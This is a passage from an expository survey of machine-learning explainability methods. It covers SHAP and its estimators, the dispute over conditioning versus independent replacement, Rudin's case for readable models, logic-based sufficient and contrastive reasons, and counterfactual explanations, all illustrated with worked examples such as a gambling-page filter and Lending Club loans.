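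Decision trees avoid this difficulty. Every case ends in one of the tree's leaves, so an average needs only the score at each leaf and the share of cases that reach it. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee introduced in 2018, uses this for random forests and boosted trees. It estimates v(S) from the shares of matching training cases in the leaves (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*). Suppose a tree gives pages with "casino" a score of 0.9 if they also contain "bonus" and 0.3 if they don't, and 60% of the training pages with "casino" contain "bonus". With only "casino" known, the estimate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. TreeSHAP needs no sampling, and its running time depends on the size of the trees instead of the number of subsets. But it works only for trees, so a firm that switches to a neural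 network needs an approximation.

### Getting more out of each run

Most of the recent work on other models tries to reach a given accuracy with fewer runs. The simplest method is paired sampling, which uses each sampled subset of features together with the subset of all the remaining features. *PolySHAP* (2026) reports that paired sampling has raised accuracy more than any other improvement to KernelSHAP's sampling.

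The gambling page shows why pairs work so well. The page scores 0.3 with only "casino" and also 0.3 with only "bonus" and "welcome", so the weight of "casino" must equal the other two weights combined. Since all three add up to 0.8, "casino" gets 0.4. The page scores 0.2 with only "bonus" and 0.4 with only "casino" and "welcome", which gives "bonus" 0.3 by the same reasoning. Two pairs are enough here because subtracting one score from the other splits the effect of any two-word combination evenly between its words. Effects that need three or more words aren't always split evenly.

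Other methods change which subsets to draw or how to use them:

- Leverage SHAP solves the same regression as KernelSHAP but draws subsets by a different rule. According to *RelShap* (2026), the chance of drawing a subset depends only on its size, a correction in the regression makes up for this, and the method comes with a proof of its accuracy.
- *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) first fits a simpler function to the sampled scores and uses sampling to correct what the function gets wrong. The better the function fits, the smaller the random error.
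- PolySHAP adds terms for combinations of features to KernelSHAP's linear model. Its estimates were more accurate than those of KernelSHAP or of sampling random orders.
- FastSHAP trains a neural network to output the weights directly. As *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes it, the network learns from many cases to satisfy KernelSHAP's regression, after which a new case needs no sampling of its own.

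Sampling is hardly a problem when features contribute independently of one another. *Shapley Values* (2025), an analysis of paired sampling, notes that KernelSHAP is exact for such a model once the sampled subsets are varied enough to determine every weight. The extra methods are useful when features interact, and PolySHAP models those interactions explicitly. But a user who sees only the final weights still can't tell that 0.4 of the gambling page's score depends on two words appearing together.

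The same regression can divide a language model's output among the words of a prompt, once someone has chosen a number to divide, such as the probability of a particular answer. Each subset of words then requires at least one run of a large model, so saving computation matters even more. With any of these estimators, someone must still choose what replaces a missing word. That choice determines the quantity being estimated, so a better estimator can't correct a poor choice.

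### Two features that always agree

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by conditioning, which means averaging the model's predictions over cases that match the known features. KernelSHAP instead fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones. Lundberg and Lee justified this as an approximation that assumes the features are independent. When features depend on each other, the two calculations can give very different weights.

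Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use a tiny example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. Features x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and both are 0 in half of all cases and 1 in the other half. The model returns x₁ and never uses x₂. The calculations below are for a case where both features are 1.

| | Replacing features independently | Conditioning on known features |
|---|---|---|
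| v, nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v, only x₁ known | 1 | 1 |
| v, only x₂ known | 0.5 | 1 |
| v, both known | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of x₁ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Weight of x₂ | 0 | 0.25 |

Under conditioning, x₂ being 1 implies that x₁ is also 1, which determines the output. This gives x₂ half the credit even though the model doesn't use it.

Janzing and colleagues conclude that independent replacement is right in principle and not just convenient. They treat the classifier as a machine whose inputs cause its output, and they distinguish an applicant's real income from the number in the income field. Setting that field by hand while the other fields vary as they normally would shows what the field does. Changing one entry doesn't change the others, however closely income and age may be related in the world. Judea Pearl's theory of causality gives exactly the independent average for this experiment.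 Janzing and colleagues wanted to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP by conditioning more accurately, and they note that the software's developers had already changed its explainer for trees.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) had made such an improvement in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They warn that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model, and they extend KernelSHAP to account for dependence. They also propose adding up the weights of features that depend on each other. This would settle the small example, because x₁ and x₂ together get 0.5 either way.

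Both groups supported their case with experiments, but these can't settle the dispute because each group assumed the answer it was testing for. Aas and colleagues measured how close each method came to the "true" Shapley values, which they defined as the conditional ones. Janzing and colleagues used linear models, including some built on smartphone recordings of people's movements, and took each feature's coefficient times its distance from the average as the truth. For a linear model, independent replacement gives exactly that value by definition.

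Like LIME's altered copies, independent replacement can run the model on impossible cases, such as x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 0 in the small example. Kumar and colleagues describe a data set whose third feature is always the product of the first two, a rule that almost any independent replacement breaks. A dishonest developer can exploit this weakness. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the artificial ones, so that KernelSHAP's explanations make the models look fair.

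Conditioning avoids impossible cases and can reveal proxies. If a lender's model uses postcodes that closely track race, an auditor who conditions may find that race has a large weight even though it isn't an input to the model. This is useful to someone investigating discrimination but misleads someone looking for a bug in the model. *The Explanation Game*, by Merrick and Taly, criticizes SHAP because it may give substantial weight to features with no role in the model.

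Conditioning also requires a model of how all the features relate to each other, and the result depends on which features are included. Kumar and colleagues show this by adding an exact copy of one feature. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, A and B, each equally often 1 and −1. The average score is 0. When both features are 1, the score is 1, and each feature gets 0.5. Adding C, an exact copy of B, raises A's share to 2/3 and gives B and C 1/6 each, although the model's score is the same in every case that can occur. If B is a person's sex and C is a harmless-looking feature that matches it perfectly, two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same model because only one included C.

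Frye and colleagues propose averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If B causes C, C's share of 1/6 goes to B, so B gets 1/3 and C gets nothing, while A keeps 2/3. Kumar and colleagues object that the explanation then depends on how much the analyst knows or assumes about causes in the world.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, conclude more broadly that the uniqueness result can't justify any particular division. The conditions single out one division only after someone has chosen v, and different choices give very different divisions. They propose Baseline Shapley, which takes every missing value from a single chosen case and has its own uniqueness proof. The first calculation for the gambling page used this method, with the empty page as the baseline.

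This makes the choice visible, but someone still has to make it. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) prefers the average output as a baseline because a single case can be arbitrary. Kumar and colleagues point out that an average can be a strange baseline too, because there may be no case with that output. In the example, the background pages score either 0.1 or 0.2, so an explanation that starts from their average of 0.18 compares the flagged page with a score that none of them has.

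Sundararajan and Najmi also found that averaging can give different weights to features that a model treats alike. Suppose a model adds two features, each either 1 or 2, and both are 2 in the case being explained. If 90% of all cases have a 2 for the first feature and 50% have a 2 for the second, the weights are 0.1 and 0.5. Janzing and colleagues don't regard this as a fault, because the more unusual value sets the case further apart from the average. "Welcome" lost most of its weight for the same reason.

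That reply is convincing as long as the reader knows that the question is why this case differs from the average. The dispute over conditioning also looks less deep once the question is clear. Independent replacement suits a developer who wants to know which inputs the model uses, and conditioning suits an auditor who wants to know what information its scores reflect. But in practice both kinds of number are called SHAP values, and a reader who isn't told which kind she has may misinterpret a weight of zero.

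### Do the conditions capture importance?

Lundberg and Lee offered some evidence that people divide credit as SHAP does. They asked recruits on Amazon Mechanical Turk to divide credit in two stories. In the first, three men together earned $1 for each correct answer given by the best scorer among them. They had 5, 4 and 0 correct answers, so they earned $5, and the Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. In the second, a sickness score was 5 for either fever or cough alone but 2 for both together, which gives each symptom a value of 1. SHAP matched people's answers much better than LIME or DeepLIFT did. The comparison used only the most common answer among 52 people for the money and 30 for the symptoms, so it doesn't show how many disagreed. The recruits also knew the whole rule in advance, unlike someone who faces a black box.

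Kumar and colleagues argue that people who ask which features matter don't want a fair division of credit. Their simplest example is a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. SHAP gives every feature the same weight, whatever its value. If x₁ is 10 and x₂ is 0.1, the product is 1 and each gets 0.5. Yet a change of 0.1 in x₂ could double the product or reduce it to zero, while the same change in x₁ would barely affect it. Equal credit can be defended because the product needs both factors, but the weights don't show which change would affect the prediction most.

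Another example has a single feature x, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the score 2 − (x − 1)². The average score is 0. Someone with x = 1 scores 2, so the feature's SHAP value is 2. This is the highest possible score, so any change in x would lower it, although the positive SHAP value might lead her to conclude that a higher x would help. The SHAP value correctly describes how she differs from the average, but it is no guide to what she should change.

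Kumar and colleagues also draw on research into how people explain things to each other. In an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, a beetle grows long wings only if it is warm and has at least one of two mutations. If the beetle has both mutations, people prefer to cite the temperature, because it was necessary and neither mutation was. Kumar and colleagues see this preference as fundamentally at odds with splitting the result among all three causes. The conflict is milder than they suggest, because the necessary cause still gets by far the largest share. Compared with a cool beetle that has neither mutation, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. However, a reader could only guess from these values that the temperature was necessary.

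A more recent objection applies even when all features are independent and the values are exact, so neither the dispute over conditioning nor sampling error can explain it away. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, consider models that use different features for different groups. Suppose a bank's model returns 1 for an existing customer with a high income and for a new customer with high savings, and 0 for everyone else. Half of all applicants are new, half have a high income, half have high savings, and the three features are independent. An existing customer with a high income and high savings scores 1, against an average of 0.5. Her SHAP values are:

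| Feature | Weight | Role in her score |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.375 | Decides it |
| High savings | 0.125 | None, since she is an existing customer |
| Existing customer | 0 | Determines that her income counts and her savings don't |

Her savings get credit because some orders reveal them before her customer status, when the model might still use them. Her status gets zero credit because its effects cancel out. Revealing it raises the expected score by 0.25 if only her income is known and lowers it by 0.25 if only her savings are known.

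Each number is defensible as part of a comparison with the average applicant, but a bank employee who reads the table as a description of how the model treated this customer would be wrong about two of the three features. Amoukou and Brunel propose grouping cases for which the same features matter and measuring, within each group, how much worse the predictions become without a feature. Their method no longer divides a single score exactly among the features. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion through logic, using functions for which Shapley values give weight to an irrelevant feature and none to a relevant one.

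## The case against approximate explanations: readable models and provable explanations

Some researchers reject LIME and SHAP for decisions about bail, loans or medical treatment. Some of them would replace the black box with a model that people can read. Others would keep it but accept only explanations that a computer can prove correct.

### An imitation is wrong wherever it differs

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, begins by arguing that a simple model could replace the black box if it matched it everywhere, and otherwise gives wrong explanations wherever the two differ. When they agree on 90% of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the reader can't tell which.

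A model that matches a black box's outputs may still not explain them, because it can use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in such data, so a model can imitate COMPAS by using race even if COMPAS never does.

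Rudin would rather have courts use a short list of rules. An algorithm called CORELS produced this one from data on Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
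4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least 1% of the training cases to be included. The search took under a minute and proved that no other list scores better. Rudin reports that the list is as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of these, nearly three in four forms will contain an error.

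The comparison with COMPAS shows that a secret model had no advantage in accuracy, but it is weaker evidence about complexity than it seems. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin acknowledges that people could probably read it if its owner published it. Her stronger evidence is that standard machine-learning methods also predict rearrest about as well as readable models do.

The dilemma also applies only to explanations that imitate the model, such as extracted trees and LIME. The counterfactual explanation "Without 'casino', this page would have passed" is true of the gambling filter, although it leaves out most of what the filter does. Rudin objects to counterfactual explanations for a different reason. A judge often has to combine the score with knowledge that isn't in the data. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. They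 could see the omission in a readable model, but a counterfactual explanation might not reveal it.

For the gambling filter, a readable replacement is easy to find. The rule "flag the page if it contains both 'casino' and 'bonus'" makes the same decision as the five-term formula on all eight combinations of words.

### What a readable model costs in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy necessarily requires complexity. She claims that for tables with meaningful features, there is often no significant difference in performance between simple and complex classifiers. Part of her evidence comes from her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Readable models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.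 Benchmarks don't measure this benefit because they keep the data fixed. When many models are equally accurate on the same data, which is called the Rashomon effect, it is more likely that at least one of them is readable.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites Hand's finding that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Even so, losing the remaining 10% might be expensive for a lender.

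Readable models have improved since then. A generalised additive model replaces each weight in a linear model with a curve:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

A reader can see from the income curve how the score changes at every level of income. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven such models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular data sets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

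The average can hide large differences between data sets. *XNNTab* (2025) reports results on seven data sets using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. XGBoost beat the better of logistic regression and a decision tree by 0.015 to 0.042 on five of them, and by 0.098 and 0.190 on the other two. The paper's own model, a neural network designed for interpretability, came within 0.02 of XGBoost on six of the seven. But this network is much harder to follow than three rules about age and prior offences, so the result supports a weaker claim than Rudin's.

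Other comparisons had similar results. According to *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), Johansson and colleagues found that readable models had a limited loss of accuracy on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, and a study of public policy problems found no direct trade-off between readability and accuracy.

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared readable methods on 216 real data sets, 79 of them for classification. No method was consistently best at classification, and the characteristics of a data set didn't reliably predict which would win. For regression, where the target is a number, they did predict the winner, and additive models and fitted formulas usually did best. The study included no black boxes, so it doesn't measure the performance gap between them and readable models. But its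 results mean a firm can't dismiss readable classifiers after trying only one. Methods designed to produce especially compact models also took much longer to train.

On tabular data, choosing a readable model usually sacrifices little accuracy but occasionally sacrifices a lot, and a firm has to measure the loss on its own data. This makes the weaker of Rudin's two policy proposals easier to defend. It would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. The stronger proposal would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists.

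### Combined models, and data without a short description

A firm that wants the highest possible accuracy may combine several models. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models, including a readable additive one, on 51 data sets selected by hand from 1,053. A simulated combination of all the models beat every individual model. A combination of additive models can remain readable, because the average of their scores is also additive and one can average their curves. A combination that includes neural networks and large collections of trees has no such simple form.

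This is a good reply to the claim that readable models lose nothing, but the size of the loss is unclear. Erickson and colleagues rank models mainly by Elo rating, a system from chess that reflects how often one model beats another. A model that always wins by a tiny margin gets a high rating, so a bank can't use the ranking to work out how many more loans it would misjudge with a readable model.

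Some data may have no small readable model. *Transparent AI* (2025) suggests that the gap may be larger for data with many features or subtle patterns, though it gives no figures. Martens and Provost's web-page classifier is linear, but its 73,730 weights are too many for anyone to read. Computing power is no longer the only obstacle to finding a shorter model. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe a method that searches for the best linear regression using a limited number of features, chosen from as many as 100,000. But a model limited to a few dozen words would probably not be enough for web pages, since the explanations for just 100 pages used 810 different words.

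Vidal and Ferry agree that readable models are preferable where possible, but say that complex ones often predict better. They also describe a way to shrink a collection of decision trees with a guarantee that no prediction changes. This avoids Rudin's dilemma, although the smaller collection may still be too large to read.

Rudin concedes that deep learning has major advantages for images, and hopes to build some readability into those models. She also notes that a logical model can be large while the explanation of each decision is short. Researchers who use logic to explain classifiers also rely on this.

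### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) review about eight years of this work in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. It uses two definitions. Let v be the case to explain.

- A set of features X is a sufficient reason if every possible input that has the same values as v on X gets the same class as v.
- A set of features Y is a contrastive reason if some possible input that differs from v only on Y gets a different class.

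Either kind of reason is minimal if no smaller part of the set would also qualify. Létoffé and colleagues call the minimal sets abductive and contrastive explanations. On the gambling page, the only minimal sufficient reason is {casino, bonus}, the same pair as the anchor with 100% precision. The minimal contrastive reasons are {casino} and {bonus}, the same sets that SEDC found.

The two methods can differ on a real page because SEDC only deletes words, while a contrastive reason may also add them. If harmless words lower the score, adding enough of them could get a page past the filter. A sufficient reason would then have to include the absence of some of those words to guarantee the decision. With 73,730 possible words, the reason could become very long. The guarantee also covers inputs that never occur, which can make a reason longer than anyone needs.

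A program can find one minimal sufficient reason by starting with all the features and trying to drop each in turn. Each time, it uses a solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, to check whether any input matches the remaining features but gets another class. If none exists, the program drops the feature. On the gambling page, it drops "welcome". It keeps "bonus" because a page with only "casino" gets another class, and it keeps "casino" because a page with only "bonus" does too.

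### Each family contains the other

A program can compute all the minimal reasons of one kind from all those of the other. The minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that include at least one feature from every contrastive reason, and the same holds with the two kinds exchanged. This result goes back to Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing system faults.

To prove this, suppose a sufficient reason shared no feature with some contrastive reason. Changing the features in the contrastive reason could then reverse the decision while leaving the sufficient reason unchanged. This would contradict the guarantee. Now suppose a set includes a feature from every contrastive reason but is not sufficient. Changing features outside the set could then reverse the decision, so those features would contain a contrastive reason that shares no feature with the set, which contradicts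 the assumption.

The filter that counts "casino or poker" once reverses the pattern in the main example. Either word is enough to flag the page, so the page passes only if both are removed.

| What the filter needs | Minimal sufficient reasons | Minimal contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|
| "casino" and "bonus" | {casino, bonus} | {casino}, {bonus} |
| "casino" or "poker" | {casino}, {poker} | {casino, poker} |

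The conversion is useful when one kind of reason is easier to find than the other. For a decision tree, a program can quickly list all the minimal contrastive reasons and then derive the minimal sufficient ones from them. A feature is relevant if it appears in at least one minimal sufficient reason, and by this result it also appears in at least one minimal contrastive reason.

### A feature that fixes the output and gets no credit

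Marques-Silva and colleagues use relevance to test SHAP. In one of their examples, a model has two features, each either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and produces these outputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the case to explain, both features are 1. Since x₁ is 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is. {x₁} is the only minimal sufficient reason and the only minimal contrastive reason, so x₂ is irrelevant.

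The average output is 0.75 when neither feature is known, 1 when only x₁ is known, 1.25 when only x₂ is known, and 1 when both are known. Learning x₁ first raises the average by 0.25, while learning it second lowers it by 0.25, so its SHAP value is zero. Learning x₂ first raises the average by 0.5, and learning it second changes nothing, so its SHAP value is 0.25. SHAP therefore gives all the credit to x₂, even though x₁ alone determines the output.

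The features are independent and the values are exact, as they were for the bank's existing customer. Létoffé and colleagues also describe examples with continuous features and smoothly varying outputs, which show that the problem is not limited to small tables of zeros and ones. For such models, someone has to choose how much the output can vary and still count as the same.

### Corrected SHAP scores

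Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's averaging but replace the value function:

v(S) = 1 if S is a sufficient reason, and 0 otherwise

In each order of arrival, the feature that first makes the set sufficient now gets a credit of 1, like a voter who turns a losing coalition into a winning one. A feature's corrected SHAP score is the share of orders in which it gets this credit. In the example above, x₁ has a score of 1 and x₂ has a score of 0. Irrelevant features have a score of zero and relevant ones have a positive score, and renaming or renumbering the classes doesn't change the scores.

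On the gambling page, the corrected scores are 0.5 each for "casino" and "bonus" and 0 for "welcome". The ordinary SHAP values are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The corrected scores show more clearly that "welcome" doesn't matter to the decision, but they no longer show that "casino" adds more to the classifier's score than "bonus" does.

The program nuSHAP estimates these scores by drawing orders at random and checking which sets are sufficient in each one. For some types of model, it can do this check exactly in a reasonable time. For complex models, it checks sets only against a sample of inputs with known outputs, such as the training data, and accepts a set as sufficient if no row in the sample contradicts it.

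This is a much weaker guarantee. If every sampled page with "casino" also contains "bonus", {casino} will look sufficient. A set also passes automatically if no other row has the same values. In a table of exact incomes, an applicant's income may be unique, and the program would then accept that income alone as a sufficient reason, even if the model ignores income.

### Is the value function to blame?

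Defenders of Shapley values can reply that these examples discredit only a particular value function. *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that each application needs a suitable value function. Létoffé and colleagues agree that the value function is at fault in these examples, and their correction depends on this.

A smaller change, averaging the decision instead of the score, gives the right values in the example above. If an output of 1 counts as 1 and any other output counts as 0, x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0, as they should.

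But this doesn't work in general. For example, a filter might flag every page that contains "casino" or lacks "poetry". Each word appears independently on half of all pages, and the page to explain contains both. "Casino" guarantees the flag, so "poetry" is irrelevant. The filter flags 75% of pages, and SHAP gives "casino" a weight of 0.375 and "poetry" a weight of −0.125. The irrelevant word still has a nonzero weight, so removing the problem requires giving up averages altogether.

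Whether SHAP's score of −0.125 for "poetry" is a mistake depends on what the reader wants to know. Létoffé and colleagues call a score misleading whenever it conflicts with relevance, so by their definition this one is misleading. But "poetry" does make a page less likely to be flagged if nothing else is known about it, which may be useful to someone comparing this page with the average.

The corrected scores can also be misread. In the bank example, the model accepts existing customers with high income and new customers with high savings. An existing customer with high income and high savings has two minimal sufficient reasons: {existing customer, high income} and {high income, high savings}. The second is sufficient because it guarantees acceptance for both existing and new customers. Her income gets 2/3, and her customer status and savings get 1/6 each. It is an improvement that her status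 no longer gets zero, but her savings still get credit even though the model doesn't use them for existing customers.

Létoffé and colleagues want researchers to reassess the most significant published conclusions that rely on SHAP. The constructed examples justify checking these conclusions, but they don't show how often SHAP misleads people about real models. Tests on 11 data sets offer some evidence. They measured, from 0 to 1, how well SHAP and the corrected scores agree on the five highest-ranked features. Average agreement was 0.84 on the iris flowers, 0.37 on census data, and 0.00 on images of handwritten digits. Létoffé and colleagues see essentially no correlation, which is hard to reconcile with the iris result. Both methods used the same samples of inputs, so the corrected scores in these tests have only the weaker guarantee, and low agreement doesn't prove that SHAP was at fault.

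### How large a model these methods can handle

The difficulty of computing an exact reason depends as much on the type of model as on its size. Fast algorithms exist for naive Bayes, linear models and single decision trees. For random forests and neural networks, finding even one minimal sufficient reason is computationally hard in general. The same is true of rule lists, so exact reasons may be hard to compute even for a model that people can read. Vidal and Ferry report that solvers have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, but they still describe scalability as an important challenge.

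The sample-based version can handle larger models because it needs only their outputs. In the 2026 tests, nuSHAP averaged 1.5 to 4.5 seconds on the ten tables. On the digit images, where the model was a neural network, nuSHAP averaged 49 seconds and SHAP took 281. These times are not evidence of how long an exact proof would take for the same network.

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) describe another exact method in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*. Many neural networks divide the possible inputs into a large number of regions and apply one linear formula within each, so a program can convert such a network into a tree that finds a case's region and applies its formula. The tree gives the same outputs as the network, but each branch tests a combination of features, and the tree can be too complex to read. Monke and colleagues therefore calculate feature weights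 from the formula for the case's region.

They report that LIME and SHAP fail to reproduce these weights, but acknowledge that such a comparison can favour whichever definition of importance one prefers. Like the gradient, weights from a single region can fail to reflect a feature that matters only for larger changes. The conversion can still be hard to scale to more complex networks, such as those for images.

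## Does a feature's weight explain the decision?

Ordinary SHAP values and the corrected scores of Létoffé and colleagues both give every feature one number. Fernández-Loría and colleagues (*MIS Quarterly*, 2022) give two reasons to doubt that such numbers can explain a decision. First, a feature with a large weight for the model's score may have no effect on the decision. Second, a reader can't tell from weights, even those computed for the decision itself, which features would have had to be different to change the decision.

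Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han prefer counterfactual explanations. Martens and Provost had defined these for documents, where removing a feature means deleting a word, so the definition first had to be extended to loans, card payments and other cases where there is nothing to delete.

### A definition for any kind of feature

The general definition replaces deletion with substitution. For every feature, someone chooses a counterfactual value in advance, such as the average income or the cardholder's home country. Let C be the system that makes the decision, I the case, and I′(E) the same case with the features in E set to their counterfactual values. Then E explains the decision if two conditions hold:

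- C(I′(E)) ≠ C(I), so changing all the features in E changes the decision.
- C(I′(E′)) = C(I) for every proper subset E′ of E, so changing only some of them does not.

If every counterfactual value is zero, this definition is the same as Martens and Provost's from 2014. Suppose a bank's system flags a card payment at a casino abroad. If the system would have approved the same payment in the cardholder's own country, the location is an explanation. If it would also have approved a foreign payment for the cardholder's usual kind of purchase, the spending category is another.

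The shortest explanation may be useless. A system that warns a man of a high risk of heart attack might not have warned a woman with the same habits, but he can't do much with that information. Fernández-Loría and colleagues therefore let the user attach a cost to each change, and their version of SEDC first expands the set with the highest value of

(score of I − score of I′(E)) / cost of E

Suppose a better diet would lower the man's score by 0.2 at a cost of 1, and a different job would lower it by 0.3 at a cost of 3. The search tries the diet first because it lowers the score by 0.2 per unit of cost, while the job lowers it by only 0.1. Giving his sex an infinite cost keeps it out of the explanation. The cost can also represent something other than money, such as how little a reader would learn from a feature.

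### Three rules and one set of weights

The argument uses three small examples. In each, the case has three features, A₁, A₂ and A₃, which all equal 1 and have a counterfactual value of 0. The system decides "yes" if the score is at least 1.

| Score | SHAP weights for the score | SHAP weights for the decision | Counterfactual explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃ | 6, 6, 10 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | {A₁, A₂} |
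| A₁A₂ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | {A₁}, {A₂} |
| A₁ + A₂ − 2A₁A₂ − A₁A₃ − A₂A₃ + 3A₁A₂A₃ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | {A₁}, {A₂}, {A₃} |

The formula in the top row gives the case a score of 22. A₃ gets the largest weight because removing it would take away 20 of those points. But A₁ or A₂ alone is enough to reach a score of 1, and A₃ adds nothing if both are missing. So the decision is "yes" whenever A₁ or A₂ is present, and A₃ can't affect it.

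An obvious remedy is to use SHAP to divide the decision instead of the score, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Moeyersoms and colleagues had already done this for web visits. A₃ now correctly gets a weight of zero, and A₁ and A₂ get half each.

The formula A₁A₂ gets the same weights, although it requires both features. Changing the decision requires changing both A₁ and A₂ under the top formula, but only one of them under A₁A₂.

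With the longest formula, the decision is "yes" for A₁ alone, for A₂ alone and for all three features together, and "no" for every other combination. Removing only A₃ from the full set therefore changes the decision from "yes" to "no". Its weight is still zero because its effects cancel out across the six orders in which the features can be added. A₃ changes a "no" to a "yes" in the two orders where it comes last, changes a "yes" to a "no" in the two where it comes second, and changes nothing in the two where it comes first.

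Different rules can share the same weights because SHAP values provide fewer equations than there are unknowns. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) points out that the SHAP values of d features give d equations for 2ᵈ − 1 unknown averages of the model's output. With three features, there are three equations for seven unknowns.

Counterfactual explanations lose information too. A rule that returns "yes" only if all three features are present has the same explanations as the longest formula: {A₁}, {A₂} and {A₃}. Its SHAP weights are 1/3 each, so only the weights distinguish the two rules. A reader of the three explanations might well conclude that all three features are necessary, although under the longest formula A₁ alone would have been enough.

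### Moving the threshold of the gambling filter

A firm can change a system's decisions without touching the model, simply by moving the threshold. The gambling page scores 0.9, and until now the filter has flagged every page that scores at least 0.5. Lower thresholds make it stricter:

| Threshold | Weights for the score (casino, bonus, welcome) | Weights for the decision | Counterfactual explanations |
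|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | {casino}, {bonus} |
| 0.35 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | {casino}, {bonus, welcome} |
| 0.25 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | {casino, bonus}, {casino, welcome} |

Changing the threshold doesn't change the weights for the score, because the score doesn't depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.35, removing "bonus" no longer gets the page past the filter, since the page still scores 0.4. Removing "welcome" as well lowers the score to 0.3, so a word that was irrelevant at the old threshold is now part of an explanation. An advertiser who saw only the weights wouldn't know that the explanation had changed.

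The weights for the decision change in the move from 0.5 to 0.35, so the remedy is worth something. But they stay the same in the move from 0.35 to 0.25, although both explanations change. At 0.35 the filter flags a page with "casino" and at least one of the other words, and at 0.25 it flags a page with "casino" or with both of the others. If a set of words is enough to get the page flagged under one rule, removing that set gets the page past the filter under the other. Two rules related in this way always have the same Shapley values, because reversing the orders of arrival turns one calculation into the other. (The rules "A₁ or A₂" and "A₁ and A₂" are another such pair.) "Casino" therefore has a weight of 2/3 both at 0.35, where removing it would get the page past the filter, and at 0.25, where the page would still be blocked.

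### Six explanations for one refusal, fifteen for another

Fernández-Loría and colleagues looked for the same effects in data from Lending Club, a platform on which private investors fund loans. They took 71,938 three-year loans at 13% interest and trained a logistic regression on 70% of them. This simple model estimates the probability of default from 12 features, such as income, loan amount and length of credit history. Lending Club had issued all these loans, so they simulated refusals by assuming that a lender turns down anyone whose estimated probability of default is above 23%.

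When SHAP weights were computed for four refused loans, with average values as the baseline, the loan amount had the largest weight every time. Loans 1 and 4 had the same top features but quite different counterfactual explanations. Loan 1 had six and Loan 4 had fifteen, and the only one they shared was that the loan was too large. The applicant for Loan 1 wanted $28,000, $16,122 above the average.

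Both applicants earned less than average. An average income alone would have been enough to get Loan 4 approved, but Loan 1 would also have needed another change, such as an average credit history. The SHAP weights don't show this difference, though it is the one that would matter most to the applicants.

The contrast between six and fifteen is less meaningful than it looks because the model treats the upper and lower ends of an applicant's FICO credit score range as two features. Ten of the fifteen explanations for Loan 4 form five pairs that differ only in which end of the range they mention.

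Loan 4 is also a real example of two rules with the same weights. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues allowed only the loan amount and income to vary, each had a weight of 0.5, and changing either was enough for approval. When they lowered the refusal threshold by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant would have had to change both, but the weights were still 0.5 each.

### What to put in place of a feature's value

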